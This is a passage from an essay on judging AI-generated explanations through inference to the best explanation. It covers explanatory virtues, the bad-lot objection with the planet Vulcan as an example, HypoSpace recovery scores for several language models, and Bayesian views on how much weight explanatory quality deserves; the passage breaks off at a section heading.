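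Consistency was almost useless for identifying the right answer, because the models could write a logically valid argument for the wrong answer as often as for the right one. Dalal and colleagues call them "strong rationalizers". Parsimony worked better because a model defending a wrong answer typically added premises until the conclusion followed. Explanations for wrong answers had on average 6% more steps and 10% more new nouns.

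Hedging was the best single predictor, but it reflects how confident the model's wording is, which isn't an explanatory virtue in the usual sense. A model may write more firmly about an answer it already favours, and the score would then reflect that leaning without showing that the explanation is good. Training a model to sound confident would make hedging useless as a predictor.

The program does not check facts, so a false premise counts against an explanation only if it weakens one of the steps. It also does not measure unification or how hard an explanation is to vary, which Dalal and colleagues considered difficult to compute.

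A measure that works for choosing among given causes can also penalize an explanation for positing a hidden one. Concept drift penalizes every noun that does not appear in the question or the answer. In a two-choice question, the answer already names the cause, so a new noun is often a sign that the explanation is strained. In an incident report, however, the true cause is missing from the data. If an evaluator compared explanations only with the symptoms in the report, "a configuration change in the load balancer" would score worse than "a problem with attachments", although the first is correct and the second only repeats the symptom.

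### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

A more ambitious scheme comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. The field needs a way to choose between explanations. For example, two research teams studied the same type of network on the same mathematical task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both looked valid. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore collected virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science and defined most of them mathematically.

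Simplicity can be measured by the number of entities in an explanation, the explanation's length in bits, or the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Work on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features of which only a few are active at once, illustrates why the choice can matter. Researchers used to measure simplicity by counting active features. When they measured description length instead, they had a principled way to decide how many features to look for and avoided needlessly splitting one feature into several.

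The framework also has a formula for how well an explanation connects several observations, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call co-explanation:

co-explanation = log [P(all the observations | E) ÷ product of P(each observation | E)]

In this formula, E stands for the explanation. If E treats the observations as independent, the result is zero. For an hour in which both services are down, the hidden fault story gives log (0.066 ÷ (0.125 × 0.125)), or about 1.4. But the formula can't distinguish a real connection from the same fact reported twice. Suppose two alerts, "error rate above 5%" and "success rate below 95%", each sound in 12.5% of hours and always together. Any explanation that gives them those probabilities scores log (0.125 ÷ (0.125 × 0.125)), or about 2.1. To avoid rewarding this, an evaluator would need to apply Schurz's requirement that the phenomena be independent in meaning.

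Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to assess four methods of explaining networks:

| Method | What it does | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Groups similar inputs or internal states and treats each group as one case | Testable; researchers can make it simpler by using fewer groups | Gives no causal mechanism and may generalize poorly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Describe internal activity as a combination of a few active features | Accurate and testable, including on new data | Can be ad hoc, since some features barely affect the network's output and researchers can keep adding more |
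| Circuits | Identify the parts of a network that carry out a task, and test this by intervening on them | Causal, accurate and testable | Each circuit stands alone, with little unification and few general laws |
| Compact proofs | Turn a proposed mechanism into a proof that the network performs at least so well | Measure accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody yet knows how to apply them to much larger networks |

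They consider compact proofs the most promising approach. One can always prove how well a small network performs by running it on every possible input, but that proof is very long. A correct account of the network's mechanism allows a shorter proof that still guarantees nearly the true level of performance. If the account is wrong, the shorter proof should give only a weak guarantee. Simplicity here means that a proof about the network is short, which is much harder to imitate than a simple writing style.

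The framework rates how much each method considers each virtue, but these ratings are not evidence that explanations with more virtues are more often correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue as a reliable indicator of truth, but they refer readers to earlier philosophical work for evidence that their virtues meet this definition. Testing whether they do would require networks whose mechanisms are already known, so that researchers could count how often the more virtuous of two explanations was the correct one.

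### Displaying virtues without the support

In Bayesian terms, a virtue is evidence for an explanation only if true explanations have it more often than false ones. Suppose 80% of true explanations of some kind are simple and unified, and 40% of false ones are. Learning that an explanation is simple and unified then doubles the odds that it is true. If a language model can write false explanations so well that 80% of them are also simple and unified, learning this does not change the odds.

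Dalal and colleagues found almost exactly that for consistency in 2024. Results from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer models. In Eulig's episode 19, the agent proposed a coherent, specific mechanism that its own data contradicted. With small models, Du and colleagues' system produced mostly wrong names, yet the evidence it gathered for them scored perfectly for reliability. Neither experiment compared how often true and false explanations have a given virtue, so they show that explanations can have these virtues without support, but not how often this happens.

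Some virtues are easier to imitate than others. A model can make an explanation sound familiar by using the usual terms of engineers or physicians, look precise by inventing figures, or look unified by writing that a single fault "accounts for all five alerts". A reader can test that last claim by comparing how probable each alert would be with and without the fault. If the fault makes only two of them more probable, it doesn't account for the other three.

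An explanation that seems simple may also have hidden adjustable parameters. "A transient network fault" names one cause, but if the model may choose afterwards when the fault began, which machines it affected and how long it lasted, it can make the explanation fit almost any log. A reviewer can count these parameters by asking the model for the details before showing it the remaining logs. The explanation may turn out to have three more parameters than "the switch in rack 12 failed at 14:05", even though it had seemed simpler.

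Explanatory virtues are even weaker evidence of truth when a system generates many explanations and keeps the most attractive one. Suppose each false explanation has a 10% chance of looking simple, unified and precise. If a system writes 20 false explanations independently, the chance that at least one looks that good is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A reader who sees only the explanation the system kept can't tell whether it was the first one written or the best-looking of 20, so the system should report how many it discarded.

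## The risk that every explanation considered is false

However well a reasoner ranks explanations, the best one will be false if the true one is missing from the list. The engineer with two failing services is choosing between a failing network switch and a faulty shared database. If the real cause is an expired security certificate, comparing the two more carefully will only help her find the better of two false explanations. A set of candidates that are all false is called a bad lot. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that the possibility of bad lots undermines inference to the best explanation (IBE), and philosophers have been responding to his argument ever since.

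### Van Fraassen's argument

Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, quotes the central passage, in which van Fraassen warns that "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". His argument runs as follows:

1. The textbook rule picks the best of the explanations that somebody has proposed. An explanation that nobody has proposed cannot compete.
2. Comparing the proposed explanations can show that one is better than the others, but not that any of them is true.
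3. To believe an explanation is at least to consider it more likely true than false.
4. The best of a lot can be more likely true than false only if the lot is more likely than not to contain the truth.
5. So anyone who believes the best explanation needs a prior reason to think that the lot contains the truth, and the comparison does not supply one.

The fourth step is a matter of arithmetic:

P(best is true) = P(best is true | lot contains the truth) × P(lot contains the truth)

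Suppose the switch would have a 70% probability of being the cause if the engineer knew that one of her candidates was right, and that there is a 60% chance that one of them is. The switch then has a probability of 0.70 × 0.60, or 42%, so it is probably not the cause. Its probability exceeds 50% only if the chance that one of the candidates is right exceeds 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 71%. Evidence that only helps her choose between the switch and the database cannot raise the switch's probability above 60%, because the candidates' probabilities add up to 60%.

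Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, attributes to van Fraassen the stronger premise that the truth is always more likely to lie outside the set of hypotheses considered, because endlessly many others would fit the same data. That premise is doubtful, since nearly all of those others may be very improbable, but van Fraassen's argument doesn't need it. Lipton grants that scientists reliably rank the theories they have, and points out that they still learn only which theory is likeliest, not how likely it is.

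### The planet Vulcan

Leverrier, whose calculations led to Neptune, later made the same kind of inference and got it wrong. In 1859 he announced that Mercury's orbit was turning around the sun faster than Newton's theory implied, even after allowing for the pull of the known planets. The excess was 38 arcseconds per century by his figures and 43 by later ones. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) He proposed that one or more unseen bodies were circling between Mercury and the sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then reported that he had seen a small dark disc cross the sun. Leverrier questioned him and believed him, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, and a few thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm a sighting.

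Astronomers also considered that Venus might be heavier than they thought, that dust near the sun might be pulling on Mercury, or that the sun might be slightly flattened. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens a little faster than the square of the distance. None of these explanations was right. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, yields the 43 arcseconds without any extra matter.

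Vulcan was a sensible first choice for Leverrier, even though every explanation under consideration was false. An unseen planet had explained the motion of Uranus only 13 years before, and a heavier Venus would have disturbed the Earth's orbit in ways nobody observed.

### Adding "none of the above"

The simplest way to address this risk is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the explanations considered is true. The enlarged set must contain the truth, because either one of the original explanations is true or the catch-all is. Peter Lipton made a proposal of this kind.

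The catch-all hypothesis, that every explanation considered is false, is hard to rank against the others. In 1859 it was true of Mercury, but it implied nothing specific about how Mercury should move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a hypothesis would rank near the bottom as an explanation, if anyone could rank it at all.

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* illustrates the point with a burglary. You come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. The hypothesis that someone broke in explains all this, while its denial explains none of it, so a rule that favours the better explanation will always prefer the break-in. The rule would also favour any other hypothesis that explained the scene, however silly, if its only competitor was its own denial.

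Lipton foresaw the difficulty of comparing a hypothesis with its denial and suggested doing so indirectly. If a third hypothesis entails that someone broke in, and it ranks above "nobody broke in", then "someone broke in" must also rank above "nobody broke in". But a hypothesis that entails a break-in only adds detail to it, such as "someone broke in at three o'clock". Dellsén replies that adding the time doesn't help if you cannot sensibly compare a break-in with its denial.

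In probability theory, the catch-all needs only a prior and a likelihood, even if it isn't a good explanation. Suppose the engineer gives the switch a prior of 30%, the database 20%, and the catch-all, which covers all other causes together, 50%. The evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the switch failed and 0.4 if the database did. If she ignores the other causes, the probability that the switch failed is 0.24 ÷ 0.32, or 75%. If she includes them, that probability depends on how well they would account for the evidence, on average. It is 70% if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.05 and 33% if that likelihood is 0.8.

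The switch is three times as probable as the database in every case. The evidence therefore settles which of the two is more probable but not whether she should believe it, which is van Fraassen's objection. Including the catch-all is still useful because it makes her state an assumption that the 75% figure leaves implicit.

### Requiring the best to be good enough

Alan Musgrave proposed that people should infer the best explanation only if it is also satisfactory, and Lipton suggested a similar condition. This would rule out inferring the best explanation when every available one is far-fetched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some experimental evidence suggests that people follow a rule like this in some contexts. But nobody has said how to determine when an explanation is good enough.

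A rule that asks only for the best plausible candidate is too weak, because it would let someone believe the first plausible explanation he thought of. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, imagines waking up to a filthy kitchen in a flat shared with two others. He is angry with one of them and at once concludes that this person made the mess, without considering the other flatmate, who is just as likely to be responsible. His explanation is plausible, since flatmates do make messes, and it has no rivals because it is the only one he considered. Requiring him to think of seven candidates first would not solve the problem, because the important one might be the eighth.

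The threshold can't be very high, either. If an explanation is "good enough" only when the evidence already justifies believing it, comparing it with rivals is unnecessary. The Vulcan hypothesis would probably have passed any threshold between these extremes, since it was definite, posited a familiar kind of object and was consistent with the best physics of the day.

### Drawing a weaker conclusion

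When one hypothesis explains the evidence better than the others, Theo Kuipers infers only that it is closer to the truth than they are. Because the premise and the conclusion are both comparative, the inference doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true.

Inferring only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals escapes van Fraassen's argument, but it requires some measure of closeness to the truth, and the conclusion can still be false. An astronomer in 1894 who thought that unseen matter explained Mercury's orbit better than Hall's altered law of gravity would have inferred that the unseen-matter explanation was closer to the truth. Hall's explanation was arguably closer, because the fault was in Newton's law. The conclusion may also be too weak to act on. Engineers who learn that blaming the switch is closer to the truth than blaming the database still don't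 know whether to replace the switch.

Dellsén prefers to weaken the conclusion differently, following Peirce. On this view, investigators should adopt the best available explanation as a working hypothesis and organize further investigation around it. A bad lot makes the working hypothesis more likely to be false, but investigators can only start with an explanation they have. Vulcan was a success by this standard, because astronomers could use the hypothesis to decide where to look.

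Shaffer wants to keep more than this. He argues that van Fraassen confuses an ideal reasoner, who knows every possible hypothesis, with a real one, who knows only those that people have formulated. On his view, a real person can reasonably accept the best formulated explanation and give it up if a better one appears. Davey replies that this is a sensible attitude during an inquiry, but it is not belief. The arithmetic supports Davey, since an engineer who gives the switch a 42% chance of being the cause may reasonably test it first, but she contradicts herself if she also believes that it is the cause.

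### Relying on background knowledge

Stathis Psillos defends belief more directly. According to Iranzo, he replies that scientists choose only from the few hypotheses that fit both the data and what they already know. Psillos argues that this background knowledge is largely true, because overwhelming evidence supports it, so the few hypotheses that fit it are likely to include a true one.

Iranzo objects that the background knowledge came from earlier choices of the same kind. Scientists selected each piece from a set of explanations that older beliefs had already narrowed, so van Fraassen can ask the same question about every earlier set. Background knowledge can also exclude the truth, as it did with Einstein's light particles. General relativity also conflicted with the theory of gravity that had made Vulcan seem necessary.

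Psillos also challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to lie outside the lot of explanations considered. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) answers that van Fraassen doesn't need to show this. Anyone who infers that the best explanation is true relies on the lot containing the truth, and so has to give a reason for thinking it does.

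Psillos also argues that the objection applies to van Fraassen's own view. Van Fraassen holds that scientists should believe only that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. But the theories considered might not include an empirically adequate one either. Iranzo replies that many theories can be adequate while only one is true, so finding an adequate one takes less luck. That is right, but van Fraassen still needs some reason to expect the theories considered to include one.

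Lipton's version of the appeal to background knowledge starts from the premise, which critics usually grant, that scientists rank theories reliably. False background beliefs would distort the ranking, so scientists who rank reliably must have mostly true background beliefs. They got those beliefs by generating and ranking theories, so they must also be good at generating true theories. Dellsén argues that "reliable" could mean either that a ranking follows the evidence or that it follows the truth. Early critics of continental drift ranked it below the theory that continents are fixed, and the evidence at the time arguably supported that ranking, although continents do move. Critics of inference to the best explanation grant only that scientists reliably rank theories by the evidence, which people can do even if their background beliefs are false.

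Psillos's reply is much stronger for familiar kinds of cause than for fundamental physics. Suppose an engineering team has solved 500 outages and kept the list of suspects it drew up at the start of each. If the true cause was on 450 of those lists, the team has reason to think that its next list has around a 90% chance of including the true cause. That figure may be too high, because it leaves out the outages that the team never solved. But it comes from checking earlier lists and not from ranking the suspects on them, so it is the kind of reason that van Fraassen asked for.

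### Whether every form of inference has the same problem

Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that the objection is misguided, because any form of inference gives bad results when its inputs are bad. An engineer who reasons "if the disk is full, the service will crash; the disk is full; so the service will crash" may be wrong if the disk isn't full, but nobody blames logic for that. Schupbach thinks IBE is likewise not to blame when all the hypotheses a reasoner considers are false.

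Dellsén's answer depends on what the premises of the inference are. Suppose you hear scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and your cheese disappears. You can think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these. Both premises are then true, because you have the evidence and the prank explains it better than anything else you have considered. Yet the conclusion that it was a prank is very improbable, because there is obviously a mouse. IBE can therefore lead from true premises to an improbable conclusion, unlike the argument about the disk, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

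Dellsén shows that a form of inference can be bad even if it works whenever at least one of the listed hypotheses is true. Schupbach could say that working in those cases is enough. Suppose a source has offered ten hypotheses and investigators have refuted nine. Inferring the tenth would pass Schupbach's test, because if any of the ten is true, it is the tenth. But the nine failures are a reason to distrust the source. Engineers who have ruled out an AI assistant's first nine diagnoses should not believe the tenth just because it is the only one left.

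### Knowing which explanations are easily available

Davey accepts that the usual versions of inference to the best explanation fail and offers a stricter one. It lets you infer an explanation if you are justified in believing that it is the best of all the easily available explanations and that it would remain the best if inquiry continued freely.

An explanation can be easily available to people who haven't thought of it. It may be in a textbook on their desk, or a physicist standing next to them may know it. The angry flatmate fails the first condition, because a minute of calm thought would have brought the other suspect to mind. Davey calls this kind of case an "easy bad lot".

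A hard bad lot is a set of explanations that are all false even after careful work. Davey's example is a search for Bigfoot in a forest whose wildlife nobody understands. After searching by day and night, in summer and winter, and with hidden cameras, the searchers may reasonably judge that the best available explanation for not finding Bigfoot is that he isn't there. But they keep being surprised by what they find in the forest. They might yet discover animals that flee faster than any they know, or that the habitable area is much larger than they thought. They can't say that their explanation would still be the best after such discoveries, so they shouldn't yet believe it.

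To justify claims about rivals that nobody has thought of, Davey borrows the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis would very probably fail such a test if it were false, whatever the truth turned out to be. A detective can rule out every suspect over six feet tall without knowing who they are. Jean Perrin similarly ruled out all outside causes for the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, because any outside cause would have made the particles move in a coordinated way, and they did not.

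Davey's rule is the most useful of these replies for an evaluator, but it largely agrees with van Fraassen. It requires the reasoner to supply the missing reason to think that no better explanation lies outside the set considered. Davey also admits that evidence strong enough to provide that reason may justify believing the explanation directly, which would make inference to the best explanation redundant.

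The second condition is also hard to apply. Davey cites Newton's law of gravity, with successes such as the prediction of Neptune, as a case where people could be confident that no rival would do as well. Astronomers with that confidence searched for Vulcan, a nonexistent planet, to explain an anomaly of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. Davey points out that relativity preserves Newton's explanation of the planets' motions as an approximation. That is true for nearly all of the motion, but not for Mercury's anomaly.

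Another, odder consequence, which Davey accepts, is that the searchers could more easily be justified in believing their explanation if an asteroid destroyed the forest, because no further search could then overturn it. By that reasoning, a disk failure that wiped out an outage's remaining logs could strengthen an engineer's case for her diagnosis, even though it would make the diagnosis harder to refute without making it more likely to be true.

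### Unconceived alternatives in the history of science

Van Fraassen's argument leaves open how often every explanation considered is false. The philosopher Kyle Stanford looked for an answer in the history of science. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, by Spelda and Stritecky, summarizes his 2006 argument. Scientists repeatedly settled on the best theory they had, then replaced it with one that nobody had conceived of earlier, even though the earlier evidence supported both equally well. He concluded that scientists today are probably in the same position, so their best theories of unobservable things probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

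Critics reply that Stanford chose his cases selectively, or that the argument threatens only theories that scientists accepted by eliminating rivals. Others concede that theories get replaced and believe only the parts that tend to survive, such as the causes that explain the observations. Spelda and Stritecky call this a retreat, since it protects theories by claiming less.

Stanford's record concerns fundamental theories, so it is a poor guide to how often engineers or physicians miss the truth. Almost every outage has a kind of cause that some engineer has already thought of. The more common danger with AI explanations is that the model leaves out the true cause even though many people could have named it.

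### How much of the possible a model covers

To measure how good a model's lot is, someone has to know everything that belongs in it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, constructed problems small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits the observations. They used three kinds of problem:

- **Causal graphs.** Changing one variable affects certain others. The model proposes a diagram of causal arrows that would produce the observed effects.
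- **Block structures.** The model sees from above which squares of a grid have blocks on them and proposes how high each stack is. Blocks cannot float. If three squares are occupied and each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid structures.
- **Inheritance rules.** The model learns whether offspring show a trait, given which parents show it, and proposes a logical rule built from operators such as "and", "or" and "not".

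They usually asked for as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses, then calculated three scores:

- validity = valid proposals ÷ all proposals
- uniqueness = distinct proposals ÷ all proposals
- recovery = distinct valid proposals ÷ all valid hypotheses

If a model makes 27 proposals for the block problem, and all are valid but only nine are distinct, it scores 100% for validity and 33% for both uniqueness and recovery. An evaluator who checked only whether each explanation fitted the data would give the model a perfect score.

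The table shows recovery at each task's hardest original setting and at two larger sizes. Chen and colleagues tested only the three strongest models at the larger sizes.

| Model | Causal graphs, 6 variables | Causal graphs, 160 valid | Blocks, 27 valid | Blocks, 125 valid | Inheritance rules, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 71.2% | 98.8% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 72.4% | 95.1% | 64.8% | 47.4% |
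| Grok-4 | 99.8% | 57.7% | 99.8% | 79.2% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5% | – | 85.2% | – | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | – | 48.7% | – | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | – | 14.3% | – | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3% | – | 6.0% | – | 11.0% |

At the two larger sizes, every proposal from the three strongest models was valid, so they missed hypotheses only because they repeated earlier ones. A program that picked valid hypotheses at random, with no memory of its earlier picks, would recover about 63% of them on average at either size. On the causal graphs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only somewhat better, and Grok-4 did worse.

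The inheritance rules were harder in a different way, because GPT-5 also proposed rules that did not fit. As the difficulty increased, its recovery fell from 100% to 72% and then 48%, and its validity fell from 100% to 75% and then 65%. At the hardest level, GPT-4o had slightly higher validity (68%) but recovered only 14%, because it kept offering the same few rules.

The models tended to miss the more complicated rules. At the hardest level, at least 96% of each model's valid proposals used three operators or fewer, and no model found a valid rule with four or five. If simple rules are more probable, a set of them may be more likely to contain the true explanation than its recovery score suggests. But such a set will always exclude the true explanation when that explanation is complicated.

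Models can also misjudge how many of the possible explanations they have found. In one problem with a single observation and 40 valid rules, GPT-4o found nine and described its search as exhaustive. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok-4 found 22, and both stopped because they judged that they had enough. An evaluator should therefore not accept a model's statement that it has considered every possibility.

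The score for inheritance rules makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Chen and colleagues merge rules that differ only in trivial ways, such as "A and B" and "B and A", but they count "A" and "A and (A or B)" separately, although these agree in every possible case. With two parents, a rule can behave in only 16 ways, and only eight of those fit a single observation. So the 40 rules describe at most eight patterns of inheritance, and a model that missed half the rules may still have found every pattern.

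Chen and colleagues also tested the models on real data showing which combinations of deletions among six yeast genes killed the cell. GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered every hypothesis that fitted the data, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 86%, and the other three models recovered none. The paper presents this as the same failure on real data, but the strongest models did not show it. All the scores are multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven hypotheses to find.

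All seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would presumably do better. An agent that can run code could solve these problems by listing all 160 causal graphs with a short program. That approach would not work for a physician or an incident team, because no program can list everything that might be wrong with a patient or a data centre.

### Why asking again may not help

The obvious remedy for a narrow lot is to ask the model for more hypotheses. Whether this works depends on how the model spreads its probability. If it proposes a particular hypothesis with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then:

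P(hypothesis appears at least once in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A hypothesis that the model proposes on average once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts. Making more attempts won't help if the model has no chance of proposing it.

Suppose 100 hypotheses fit the data, but each time the model is asked for one, it gives one of the same five 99% of the time. After 100 attempts, you can expect at most 5 + 100 × 0.01, or six, different hypotheses. After 1,000 attempts, you can expect at most 15. All of these may fit the data, so checking each one won't reveal a problem. Twenty matching answers may also look like strong confirmation when they only show that the model tends to produce that answer.

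Chen and colleagues tested this on the hardest inheritance problems by allowing three times as many proposals. Claude Opus 4's recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points, GPT-4o's fell by 1.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 9.9. Recovery can fall because the models see their earlier proposals, so a longer run is not just a short run with more attempts. Settings that make a model's wording more random didn't reliably help either.

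Asking for a different kind of hypothesis worked better for some models. Chen and colleagues told them to propose rules with no operators, then one, then two, and so on. Overall recovery rose for four of the seven models but fell for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with DeepSeek-R1 dropping from 25.6% to 6.4%. Four models found at least one of the complex rules that all had missed before, and Grok-4 found 17% of them. However, the method divided the attempts using the true number of valid rules at each level, which nobody would know in a real investigation.

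### AI as a source of missed explanations

Spelda and Stritecky see machine learning as a remedy for bad lots. They argue that scientists miss alternatives partly because all humans share the same habits of thought. A learning system that works differently could explore possibilities that people leave out. If scientists take its results into account when building a theory, a rival that nobody has thought of yet is less likely to overturn it later.

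Generative adversarial networks consist of two neural networks in competition. One turns random numbers into artificial examples, and the other classifies examples as artificial or real. As both improve, the artificial examples come to resemble real observations without copying them. Physicists have used such networks to produce maps of how matter bends light across the sky and to simulate showers of particles in colliders. In one project, a network generated maps of hydrogen in the universe about 100,000 times as fast as a conventional simulation, so researchers could compare telescope data with many more predictions.

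These examples support the argument less than Spelda and Stritecky suggest. The cosmology networks learned from simulations that already assumed a physical theory. They can show what else that theory allows, which may reveal a prediction nobody had noticed, but they do not propose a different theory. A similar network trained on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's law would have produced more Newtonian orbits. An experiment that generated new supersymmetry models fits the argument better because its output was a set of theories, though all of them came from a class that physicists had already defined.

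Spelda and Stritecky also acknowledge that these networks always suffer to some degree from mode collapse, in which a network keeps producing the same few kinds of example. They recommend training several networks with different designs and starting points, since each may produce kinds that the others miss. They leave it to scientists to check whether the results are credible.

Their argument is harder to apply to language models, which learn from human writing and so pick up many human habits of thought. Yet a language model can still find explanations that particular people have overlooked, as Claude did when it traced the elliptic-curve seeds to a random number generator. That explanation was an ordinary possibility that required no new concept, and a colleague from another department might have suggested it too.

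Pooling sets of explanations from different sources helps to the extent that the sources miss different things. If two sets each have a 60% chance of containing the truth and their failures are independent, the combined set has an 84% chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If both always fail on the same cases, the combined set is no better than either one. Models trained on much of the same text will probably fall somewhere in between. Tran and colleagues studied 125 cloud incidents, for which three models proposed 375 causes in total. Annotators accepted 99 of these causes. Even if each accepted cause belonged to a different incident, all three models missed the true cause in at least 26 incidents.

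## How much probability a good explanation should add

Suppose a diagnostic model outputs a 60% probability that a failed network switch caused an outage, along with the explanation that one broken switch would neatly account for every alert. Philosophers disagree about whether that neatness is a reason to go above 60%. William Roche and Elliott Sober hold that once the evidence has fixed the probabilities, the fact that a hypothesis would explain the evidence adds nothing. Peter Lipton and others let explanation help set the prior and the likelihoods, then apply Bayes' rule. Igor Douven argues that the best explanation sometimes deserves more probability than Bayes' rule gives it.

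### When the frequencies are already known

Roche and Sober (2019) imagine that you have examined a large random sample of people over 50 and know what share of those with lung cancer had smoked heavily before that age. If that share is 60% and Joe has lung cancer, the probability that he smoked heavily is 60%. You then learn that smoking causes lung cancer, so Joe's smoking would explain his illness, but the probability that he smoked heavily is still 60%. It would also be 60% if you had learned instead that the statistician Ronald Fisher was right that a gene causes both the craving to smoke and the cancer, in which case Joe's smoking would not explain his illness.

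Let H be the hypothesis, O the observation, and EXPL the statement that H would explain O if both were true. Roche and Sober's claim is that O screens off EXPL from H:

P(H | O and EXPL) = P(H | O)

The same reasoning applies to outages. In the invented example of the failed attachments, the probability of a load balancer change was 40%. Suppose that figure came from counting past failures of the same kind, and a model now describes how such a change blocks uploads. The description may help engineers fix the problem, but it should not raise the 40%, because the count already reflects any such mechanism.

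In *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, McCain and Poston give much the same reply as they give to van Fraassen. They argue that explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change when new evidence arrives. Suppose two engineers each give a 50% chance that a server's next crash will happen at night. One started with no idea of the rate and has seen ten crashes, five of them at night. The other knows that the crashes are caused by a random timer that is equally likely to go off at any hour. If the next ten crashes all happen at night, the first engineer should move to about 73%. The second has reason to stay close to 50%, at least until she begins to doubt the timer.

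But both engineers started at 50%, so this reply doesn't show that explanation raises a probability. Roche and Sober also point out in *Explanatoriness and evidence* that McCain and Poston accept the screening-off claim for cases like Joe's, where the frequencies are known.

The claim that explanatoriness adds no support is much less convincing when the statistics are not known. In *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*, Roche and Sober respond to Nevin Climenhaga, who objects that the claim is wrong about a slightly different case of smoking and cancer. For instance, someone who has never seen the statistics but learns that smoking causes lung cancer has a good reason to think it more likely that Joe smoked. One could answer that background beliefs about causes are what raise the probability. But Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*,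 argues that explanation can matter in its own right even when it matters because of background beliefs.

So the screening-off argument is strongest for familiar faults with long records, and weak when a model's explanation relies on a mechanism whose frequency nobody has recorded.

*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* accepts Roche and Sober's point about probability but argues that explanatory virtues can justify a belief without raising its probability. In an example from the philosopher Lara Buchak, your phone is missing and either Jake or Barbara took it. All you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The probability that Jake took it is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, but Buchak denies that you should believe he did. Now suppose that men and women steal phones equally often, but you learn that yours held photographs proving Jake's involvement in a crime. If this also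 brings the probability to 91%, believing that Jake took it seems justified, because you would understand why he did. A manager deciding whom to blame for the outage should therefore consider more than probability, although an engineer deciding which component to test first can rely on probability alone.

### Explanation inside Bayes' rule

In *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, Pettigrew (2021) recalls an evening at his friend Robert's house. The two had just passed an empty bathroom. From the kitchen, they saw a shadow go towards it and come back, and then a second shadow come from it. Robert concluded that they had seen a ghost, but Pettigrew thought they hadn't noticed Robert's mother going in.

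Under Bayes' rule, they could disagree about the prior or the likelihood. Robert may have given ghosts a higher prior, or he may have thought that a ghost, if one existed, would be quite likely to appear in this way. A better explanation can therefore have a higher probability because its prior is higher, its likelihood is higher, or both.

If two hypotheses both guarantee the evidence, only the priors can favour one of them. In other cases, only the likelihoods can favour the better explanation. Suppose an urn holds either two violet balls and one green, or two green and one violet. The first hypothesis better explains a violet draw, and the second better explains a green one. The same priors can't favour the better explanation in both cases, but the likelihoods can. A violet draw has probability 2/3 under the first hypothesis and 1/3 under the second, and these values are reversed for a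 green draw.

Lipton recommended that Bayesians use explanatory considerations to set both kinds of number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions how this advice would apply, since ordinary Bayesianism permits any priors that obey the laws of probability. Your neighbour could think that explanation has nothing to do with truth and still happen to give the best explanation a higher prior than you do. Lipton's advice doesn't settle whether he should lower that prior to match yours or raise it further.

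Jonathan Weisberg's more definite proposal starts from the principle of indifference, under which a reasoner with no relevant information gives rival hypotheses equal priors. But these priors depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the rivals are "switch" and "database", the switch gets 1/2. If they are "switch", "database index" and "database disk", it gets 1/3. Weisberg suggests that explanatory considerations can rule out some divisions and give weights to the rest. For example, if the first division has a weight of 3/4 and the second 1/4, the switch gets 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3, or about 46%. Weisberg admits, however, that it is unclear how explanatory considerations would produce the weights.

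Others treat explanatory quality as a rule of thumb for people who can't calculate the probabilities. An engineer may not know what prior to give a switch failure, but may be able to judge that it would explain the alerts well and infer that its probability isn't tiny. Samir Okasha, Timothy McGrew and Finnur Dellsén have defended versions of this view. Critics object that it gives IBE no independent role, since a reasoner who could calculate the probabilities would not need it. Even if the critics are right, the rule is still useful to an engineer who has to estimate a prior somehow.

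Defenders of this general approach disagree about which probabilities explanation affects. Okasha holds that good explanations have high priors, while Climenhaga says explanation affects only likelihoods. Michael Huemer also thinks inference to the best explanation should follow Bayes' rule, and he rejects bonuses for good explanations because they make a person's probabilities inconsistent over time.

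### A bonus for the best explanation

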